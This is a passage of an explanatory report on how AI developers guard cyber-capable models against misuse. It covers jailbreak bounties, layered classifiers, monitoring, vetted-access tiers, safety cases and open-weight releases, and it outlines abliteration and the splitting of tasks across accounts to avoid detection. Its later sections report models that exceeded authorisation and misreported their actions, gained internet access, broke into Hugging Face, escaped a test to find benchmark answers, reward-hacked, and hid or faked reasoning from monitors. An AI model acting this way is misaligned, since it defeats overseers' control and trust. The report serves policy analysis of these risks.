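| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | No figure given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The models cannot be ranked by these times. A bounty's total combines many people's hours. If 50 people each spend 20 hours, the total is 1,000 hours, but nobody has tried an attack that takes one person 30 hours. Even if every hour were equally useful, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours would be compatible with a true rate of one every 333 hours, and ten people working full time would put in that many hours in less than a week.

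The subject also matters. Detecting requests about a few weapons topics is easier for a classifier than distinguishing attackers from defenders who ask for the same code.

Testers also get access that outsiders lack. When AISI examined OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections and enforcement. An outsider would probably need longer to get past the safeguards and might lose several accounts while trying. But criminals have no deadline, and they outnumber AISI's testers.

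Independent results may also become harder to get. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI can still find problems after release, but people will already be using the model before Anthropic can fix them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in December with the cyber safeguards off, so that test does not show how well they hold under attack.

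### Making a bypass expensive

An attacker needs only one phrasing of a forbidden request that works, so a developer has to anticipate all of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and considers it likely that someone will eventually find universal ones. It aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly.

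An example with invented numbers shows how the two aims work together. Suppose a bypass takes 200 hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, so it costs the attacker $20,000, and then earns $5,000 a day until the developer closes it. The attacker loses $5,000 if the developer closes it after three days, but makes $30,000 if that takes ten days. The attacker breaks even after four days, or after eight if the bypass takes twice as many hours to develop.

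Twenty criminals can cut the cost of a bypass to $1,000 each by sharing it, although the extra traffic makes discovery more likely. The quality of the repair matters just as much. If the developer blocks only the exact technique, attackers might find a variation in 20 hours and would recover the $2,000 cost in half a day.

Developers make misuse harder by stacking safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later checks of records to detect misuse. Without the other two layers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat older models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one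 attacker.

Safeguard layers help most when they fail on different requests. If the model's refusals and the classifiers each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same attacks, the second layer adds nothing. OpenAI therefore trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

The number of steps in an attack matters in a similar way. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards along the way. Suppose an attack takes five steps that all need the model's help. An attacker with a 10% chance of getting each answer would complete all five once in 100,000 tries on average. A universal jailbreak that works 90% of the time at each step raises the chance of completing them to 59%. Testers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and finding a narrow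 one isn't necessarily an emergency.

### After a bypass

A developer can learn of a bypass from its own monitoring, a researcher's report or a boast on social media. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a response team around the clock. Reporting programmes work because many people who enjoy breaking safeguards don't want to hurt anyone, but a criminal with a profitable bypass has little reason to report it.

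Some jailbreak claims turn out to be unfounded. After one researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the others contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material. That is reassuring, but such a review finds only what the reviewers or their software can recognise as dangerous.

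When a claimed attack is real, the developer reproduces it, then searches its records for other people who used it. It can add the attack and variations on it to the classifiers' training examples and test again. For Astra, OpenAI reran the cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models, along with systematic variations, and none produced a working exploit that earned credit on ExploitBench. This suggests that OpenAI's repairs covered more than the exact wording of old attacks. Attackers will also try techniques that nobody has reported yet, so OpenAI keeps its automated attackers running after launch.

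OpenAI's systems send accounts that cross a risk threshold to a closer automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. Depending on the findings, the company may watch the account more closely, make the model refuse more, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or, as the bluntest response, suspend the account. The options short of suspension matter because a security researcher's account can look much like an attacker's.

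Banning only the attacker is also harder when the customer is another company. If thousands of people use a model through one firm's app, suspending the firm would cut off all of them because of one person's attack. OpenAI lets such firms attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can restrict only the person responsible. Someone who loses an account can open another or buy resold access, so bans work best where new accounts are hard to get.

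### Why Anthropic keeps the records for 30 days

OpenAI warns that a user can split a harmful task across sessions, accounts and products so that each step is permissible on its own. For example, a user might ask how a program checks passwords and, a week later from a different account, ask how to run a command on many machines at once. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would classify both questions as ordinary.

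Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as honest users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the chance that the person is an attacker to only about 0.003%. Ten from the same person raise it to about 37% if each is independent evidence. In practice they are not independent, because an honest penetration tester also asks many questions of this kind. The pattern justifies a closer look more often than a ban, and detecting it requires stored records.

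Usage records also help developers investigate past misuse. If a researcher reports a new bypass today, the developer can search last week's traffic for earlier uses of it, identify the accounts and perhaps warn a victim. A developer that deletes its records immediately can still close the bypass but cannot find out who has already used it.

Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. The rule applies whether customers use the models through Anthropic or through another company, such as a cloud provider. Anthropic promises to use the data only for safety purposes, not to train new models. It also promises to log every time a person looks at the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic expects to use the data to find harmless requests that its classifiers blocked, too.

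Anthropic says that its data retention policy "carries real costs for us with customers", but has not said how large they are. A law firm or hospital might object because it has promised its own clients that nobody else will keep their information, and because each extra copy could be stolen. Mowshowitz gave data retention as only one of the causes of Anthropic's weaker third quarter, so that quarter's figures do not show how much business the policy lost.

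OpenAI made a different compromise with its monitor for agents that exceed their instructions. Under its "Zero Data Retention" commitments, OpenAI does not keep certain customers' content, so it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some requests through its programming interface also carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into a complete record of what the agent did or pause the conversation automatically. The monitor is meant more for accidents than for attacks, but a search for misuse across conversations would face the same difficulty.

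Anthropic's 30-day retention period is short compared with the time a patient attacker can take. If someone spreads the steps of a project evenly over three months, Anthropic will never have more than a third of them on record at once, unless an early step looks suspicious enough to keep. A longer period would let Anthropic catch more of these projects but would also drive away more customers. Anthropic has not published evidence that 30 days is the best balance, and outsiders cannot work it out without knowing how long real attacks take.

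### When one success is enough

Monitoring works best against people who need to misuse a model repeatedly. If it has a 10% chance of catching each session of misuse, it will catch an attacker who needs 50 sessions 99.5% of the time, but one who needs a single session only 10% of the time. Fraud gangs and ransomware crews that want the model's help against many victims resemble the first attacker, but even they would complete about nine sessions, on average, before being caught.

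Once a model has written an exploit, the attacker can use it on thousands of machines without sending another request, and closing the account does not take the code back. Anthropic recognises this problem in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks. Under that scale, a single output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, may call for its own response even if the jailbreak technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. When the output is a flaw of this kind, fixing the software may do more good than fixing the safeguard.

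GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in to AISI's hardest simulated network took just over five hours. A team that needs a day to investigate an alert would be too late to stop an attack that fast, though it could still warn the victim and help protect the next target. Only safeguards that act while the model is working could stop the attack in time.

For biological weapons, the strategy depends on OpenAI's assumption that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way. This is why OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting through. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with this assumption for novices, who struggled for weeks even with AI and would have given a monitor many chances to notice them. But an expert team may need help with only one step, know exactly what to ask, and phrase the question as any legitimate laboratory would.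 OpenAI calls its assumption a hypothesis, and nobody can test it safely against real attackers.

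## How companies choose who gets which version of a model

Monitoring may catch an expert attacker too late, so developers also decide who can use a model. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions and released the larger ones in steps. In August, two outside researchers published a replication of the full model, which limited what the delay could achieve. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the delay worked or that it was unnecessary.

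### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Over a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

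Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to offer models of that class widely one day, after trying new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

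On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing. They came from 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

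Fixes have come much more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined 37,966 findings that Anthropic itself had reported, apparently a different set from the 129,000. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. About 1,650 of the findings were duplicates.

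The true number of repairs is probably higher, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until a repair exists, and maintainers may repair their code without anyone updating the record. But even if the number were ten times as high, about 94% of the findings would remain open. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider defence effort called the Cyber Mission in October, it said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

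Glasswing's partners had a nine-week head start before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, an equivalent without safeguards would be publicly available between August and November. VulnCheck published its count on November 9, so most of these flaws may still have been unfixed when the head start ended.

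### From one restricted model to two versions

On June 2 Anthropic still called it a major challenge to make cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's classifiers, for vetted users. With Mythos Preview the company had controlled only who could use the model, but now it could also control what each group could get from it. Fable sends risky requests to Opus 4.8, which Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called "the core of why we have been able to release Fable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026).

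Anthropic widened access again on August 21 by putting Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan could use the product, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. They could therefore benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws without getting its other capabilities. Anthropic also promised to build Mythos 5 into its partners' security tools, started a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and said it would expand its vetting programme.

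That expansion came on October 6. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) combines Glasswing and the older programme for security professionals into three tiers of trusted access, in which vetted users get a version of a model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic says its public models still block most cyber work.

### How Anthropic vets applicants

All three tiers include the same models, now up to Mythos 5.2. They differ in which requests the safeguards let through, according to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

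| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Break-in tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Typical users | Security staff, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Penetration-testing firms, companies' own attack teams | Teams that test power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks |
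| Open to individuals | Yes, on a paid plan | No | No |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A hospital's system administrator, for example, might want help analysing malware. The hospital applies for Defense Access with its legal name, address and registration number, and the administrator proves their identity. The hospital also describes its security work and attests that its staff log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and that at least every seven days it replaces the keys its software uses to reach Claude. Once Anthropic approves the application, the model should help with the malware, although Anthropic warns that its classifiers will still block some permitted work.

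If the hospital also wants exploits to test its own network, it needs Red Team Access. To get it, the hospital must show that it has a real security programme, for example with a recognised certificate, and that its testers are competent. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks the organisation to confirm this because a classifier cannot tell whether a penetration tester has permission. But Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for each test, and even if the organisation is honest, one of its employees could still attack someone else.

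Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It forbids some requests in every tier, including help with extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. A firm that wants to use the model on behalf of clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let a firm's customers give the model instructions. Without these restrictions, one approved firm could give thousands of people Anthropic hasn't checked access to the unlocked model.

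The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for turning an organisation away. Anthropic considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, though some are exempt. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its filters.

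Strict vetting also turns away honest defenders. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people and firms apply, ten of them are attackers, and the checks reject 99% of attackers and 10% of honest defenders. The programme would admit an average of one attacker every ten rounds, but reject 999 honest defenders in each round. Anthropic softens this by giving applicants rejected for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for, and by letting people reapply after seven days.

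### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI chose a larger initial group than Anthropic. A week after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, OpenAI shared a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with hundreds of organisations and said that thousands more partners would get it within weeks, according to The Straits Times. Some security experts argued against Anthropic's narrower release because a wider one could have let more researchers learn what Mythos could do and start using it for defence. Others praised the restriction.

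In its action plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that advanced hacking skill is unlikely to stay limited to a few people, and that trusted people across society should therefore have the tools to defend themselves. If attackers will soon get an equivalent model, delaying defenders' access leaves them less time to prepare. But the argument is weaker for a model well ahead of all others, because each account that reaches an attacker then provides a capability they couldn't get elsewhere.

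OpenAI runs a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for users of its public models. When it began in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity and companies could apply for a whole team. Those who passed got fewer refusals. The programme also gives OpenAI an alternative to suspending a security researcher whose work looks like an attack.

### Google's two weeks with Gemini 4 Argon

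Before Google restricted a flagship model, it had already begun offering separate versions to different users. On September 2 it launched Gemini 3.8 Flash for everyone and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for vetted security researchers, both built on the same foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). The cyber model was available only through the new Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among the defenders the program prioritizes.

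On September 30 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but said it would not yet release it to the public (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). A very small group of testers would use it for cyber defence. Google planned to extend access to subscribers of AI Ultra, a paid plan, once it judged the model robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). On October 13 it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

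Thirteen days may be long enough to test safeguards and correct some weaknesses, but it is far too short for defenders to make many repairs, given how slowly Glasswing's findings have led to fixes. Google's restriction therefore makes more sense as a last round of testing than as a head start for defenders. It also earned the company headlines about how powerful its model was, and would have done so whether or not the delay made anyone safer.

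Google has kept separate versions since. In late November it listed a cyber edition of a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, next to the ordinary one on its cloud service, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. All three companies now do broadly the same thing, offering a guarded model to the public and a more permissive one to people they have checked.

### Thresholds, risk reports and safety cases

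Companies base these choices on written policies. Most policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add protections. Examples include Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, which cover chemical and biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing severe harm and needs safeguards even during development.

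When a developer sets a threshold, it promises to act if a model reaches it. It makes that promise before knowing which of its models will do so, which makes it harder to lower the standard later for a model it badly wants to sell. But each threshold covers only one danger, and a model can fall just short of several. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also called for regular risk reports, in which the company has to justify the overall level of risk. The reports describe what its models can do, how people might use them to cause harm, what protections are in place and how much risk remains.

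OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August. On September 20 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on October 1. In *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (2026), published in November, the company reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

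The same document introduces safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before it goes to the public. Suppose a team argues that a model will not help criminals carry out large cyberattacks because classifiers stop nearly all attempts and monitoring catches the rest in time. A reviewer could accept the evidence about classifiers but point out that the model can complete an attack in five hours, while investigators need a day. The team would then have to speed up its monitoring or make a better argument.

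Writing a safety case is more demanding than checking a test score against a threshold, because the team has to explain why the evidence supports its conclusion. The result is also easier to skew, because the writers know which conclusion their employer hopes for and reviewers can miss a weak step in a long document. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewer has the power to reject it.

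Companies sometimes decide against releasing a model. At the end of September, OpenAI halted the launch of a new model that had fallen short in safety tests, because of concerns that it might go beyond what users had authorised and not accurately report what it had done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems in London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. Fazl Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, also welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

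### Room for commercial judgment

The word "sufficient" gives companies the most discretion. A policy may require sufficient safeguards for a model above a threshold, but tests rarely show clearly whether safeguards are sufficient. Outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards before launch gave mixed results, and a cautious company could have waited for better results under the same rule. Anthropic instead launched the model with a wide safety margin, which was also defensible and brought in revenue sooner.

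Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). Another group, of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, considers longer-term questions. These people may take safety seriously, but the company employs or appoints all of them, and they know what a delay would cost it.

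The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and not to meaningfully increase the overall danger. This provision makes the marginal-risk argument part of company policy and lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others.

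Companies can have commercial as well as safety reasons for giving some people access first. Google planned to give Argon to its testers and then to AI Ultra subscribers, and Anthropic first put Mythos 5's code scanning in a product for Enterprise customers. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* lists Google Cloud customers among the trusted groups that Fairwind serves. Starting with paying customers can be safer because they are fewer and easier to trace than anonymous users. But a subscription proves only that someone can pay, and a hospital that uses a competitor's cloud service may need protection just as much as a Google Cloud customer does.

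The companies write these rules themselves and can change them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this year. A revision can fix a bad rule, such as a threshold that measures the wrong skill. It can also remove a rule that would soon have blocked a profitable release. Outsiders can compare the old text with the new, but they usually cannot see the tests and discussions behind the change.

### Large partners and small defenders

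All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security software and could use Mythos Preview months before rival firms in Europe or Asia. The June expansion reached 15 countries, but Anthropic did not name the new members, so outsiders cannot check how many were small or foreign. The US government also takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, which may make the strongest tier harder to get for organisations from countries that have poor relations with the United States.

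Starting with large organisations was still reasonable in April. Anthropic had to choose quickly, and it could check a famous company more easily than an unknown one. The partners also maintained much of the world's most important software, so most people could benefit from the repairs without having access to the model. This justification weakens with time, because after several months widely used products should have fewer flaws, and more of the remaining danger lies in systems that only their owners can inspect.

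Defense Access addresses part of the complaint. An independent bug hunter can now apply with a passport and a paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. These requirements exclude some competent people, such as skilled beginners without certificates, but dropping them would make it much easier for a criminal to pose as a new firm.

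A small organisation also needs someone to act on what the model finds. On October 8 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to work out which reports are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports. If each report took two hours to check, a figure chosen only for illustration, volunteers would have spent 38 of 68 hours on reports they rejected. A project with one part-time maintainer could easily become less secure if false reports take up the time needed for real ones.

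Money for repairs may therefore help small defenders more than further access would. Glasswing began with up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, so it paid for far more searching than fixing. The $35 million fund in August reduced this imbalance. A developer could also wait to report each flaw until it has tested a repair, although the software's maintainers would then learn of some flaws later.

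### Stolen and resold accounts

Vetting checks the person who applies, but someone else may end up using the account. A stolen Red Team account should sell for much more than an ordinary account from an illegal reseller, because it has exploit writing unlocked while the ordinary account still has the public safeguards. Unlocking more for trusted users therefore gives thieves more reason to steal their accounts.

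The risk of account theft also grows as a programme adds users. Suppose each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having their account stolen in a given year. If 50 organisations have 25 users each, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 71%. With 200 organisations it is over 99%, and the expected number of thefts is five. The theft rate is invented, but adding users raises the risk whatever the real rate is, so a programme that wants to reach thousands of small defenders has to plan for stolen accounts.

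Anthropic's requirements for members include replacing keys every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, even Defense Access will require a login method that a fake website cannot capture, and it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Members of the two higher tiers must use devices that their organisation controls and run background checks. If an organisation exceeds its limit of approved users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it complies. These measures cost money, and a large company probably has most of them already, so the protection against theft makes the programme harder for small defenders to join.

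In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, who works in security, writes that access to Mythos is restricted "except for when it's not" and compares the programme with the identity checks that banks must carry out. A bank has to know who its customers are and can be liable for what criminals do with its accounts, even if it chose not to check. Identity checks have not ended money laundering, but they make it more expensive and give investigators a name to start from. AI companies have copied these checks voluntarily, without the same liability for failing to make them work.

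### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people in the industry now doubt that even vetted outsiders should get the next models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They say that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

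The reported problems are mostly about controlling the models. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, even if that means bypassing a safety rule. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but according to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Better defences against jailbreaks would not solve either problem, because they protect against dishonest users, and a model can cheat or hide its reasoning even when the user is honest.

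The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of a research department. Worried employees also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed in its reply that staff hold these views. A spokesperson for OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it may slow down or hold back, even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

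The break-in at Hugging Face by an internal OpenAI model supports Anthropic's point. A company's own staff may also run a model with weaker safeguards and more direct access to valuable systems than customers would get. Keeping the model internal prevents ordinary criminals from using it, so it reduces misuse more than it reduces accidents. It also removes some pressure to make the model safe, because nobody outside the company is waiting for it and fewer outsiders will test it. OpenAI's new review before staff can use a model is therefore at least as important as its review before public release.

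Internal use also leaves the benefits with very few people. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Everyone can read and build on a published proof, but the company decides what to publish. It could also use the same model to improve its products, trade on its insights or build an even stronger model without telling anyone. Wide release at least lets competitors, customers and governments see what the company's model can do.

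Selling the results of a model's work would be a compromise. Some of the people Mills describes want companies to keep frontier models in-house and offer products built on them for business, science or mathematics. Claude Security already works somewhat like this for code. A narrow product gives an attacker fewer ways to use the model for other purposes, although someone could still submit another company's stolen code and receive a list of its flaws. Such a product also lets a hospital or a small firm benefit without passing the checks for an unlocked model. But the developer would still decide which products to build.

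## Releasing the weights, which cannot be taken back

Other developers publish their models' weights, which they cannot later take back. A company that keeps a model in-house can still decide to release it.

### What a downloaded model leaves behind

People who download a model run it on their own or rented machines. They can run a classifier alongside it, and companies that host open models for customers may well do so, but an attacker will leave it out. The developer doesn't see their requests, so it has no records to search and no account to suspend. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Forkast points out that people can copy the weights from site to site and run them on computers with no outside connection.

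A downloaded model still refuses forbidden requests, but users can remove this behavior. They can fine-tune the model, training it further on examples in which it answers such requests. They can also use a method called abliteration, which needs no further training. The user runs the model on forbidden and harmless requests, compares its activations to find the pattern that accompanies refusals, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. People also share models already altered in this way, so an attacker may not need to know how the method works.

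Developers also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, the change applied to everyone who used the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny that same month for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had already published the weights, so it could offer a better-behaved successor but could not correct the copies people had.

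Licences set some legal limits, such as the acceptable-use rules that come with Meta's open models. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, notes that many of these terms have not been tested in court. They may restrain a company with a legal department, but they are unlikely to restrain a ransomware gang.

In the earlier formula, publishing the weights moves q, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, towards one, and m, the chance that monitoring then stops it, towards zero. The expected harm becomes roughly N × H, the number of serious attempts times the harm each one adds. With the same invented numbers as before, 200 attempts a year lead to two harmful incidents if the model is hosted and 200 if its weights are public. If the hosted model has a benefit of $400 million and loses $50 million of it to wrongful blocks, it remains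 worthwhile until each incident adds $175 million of harm. The published model blocks nobody and so keeps the full $400 million, but it stops being worthwhile once each attempt adds $2 million of harm on average. Even if openness tripled the benefit, the limit would be $6 million. A developer therefore needs good evidence that the model would give an attacker little help, even without safeguards.

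The developer also has to judge the model's danger correctly before release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is far more dangerous than its tests suggested and causes $500 million of harm a month. If a company hosts the model and withdraws it after one month, the expected loss is $50 million. If the weights are public and the harm continues for a year, the expected loss is $600 million. The release may add less harm once someone else publishes an equally capable model, since attackers would then have had the same help anyway, but that would not undo a catastrophe in the first month.

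### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's own hacking ability before publishing it. It launched the model as a hosted service on October 23, 2026, and released the weights on November 4. Anyone can now download them from Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. The model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security material in the general data for mid-training, a phase that follows the model's first, broad training. The other was a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public version, Moonshot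 removed the security data from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the two versions on an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run commands the attacker chooses. The software's usual protections against exploits stay on.

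| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The extra training would have added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, which hinders someone who needs to exploit one particular flaw but would make little difference to someone who can use any of several. If the tasks were independent, the released model would solve at least one of two about 96% of the time, and the unfiltered model 99%.

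Moonshot's test is apparently much easier than ExploitBench, perhaps because of the hints, so an 81% score does not mean that K3.1 Pro can exploit four out of five flaws it meets in practice. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when the British and American AI safety institutes tested it in July, it failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best proprietary models, with safeguards off, averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. K3 still completed a simulated attack on a network, as TechInformed reported, so it was not harmless. Moonshot's test is most useful for comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro, because only the security data should differ.

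According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. It also argues that open weights should not push the absolute limit of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. But those models come with safeguards that attackers must first get past. Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek is better support for the release. If DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash really is slightly better than K3.1 Pro at writing exploits, attackers already had most of what K3.1 Pro could give them.

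Maier welcomes the publication of both scores and suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. The scores would be more informative if outsiders could repeat the test.

### How filtering works, and whether it lasts

Developers filter a model's training data to try to stop it from learning dangerous material, whereas refusal training teaches it not to share what it has learned. They cannot read trillions of words, so they use software to sort the documents. Typically, a simple first pass finds documents with suspicious terms, and a classifier then examines those. The developer removes the dangerous ones and trains the model on the rest. If the filter is too narrow, the model still learns the material from documents the filter missed. A filter that is too broad also removes legitimate knowledge, and unlike a wrongful block by a classifier, this affects every user and has no fallback.

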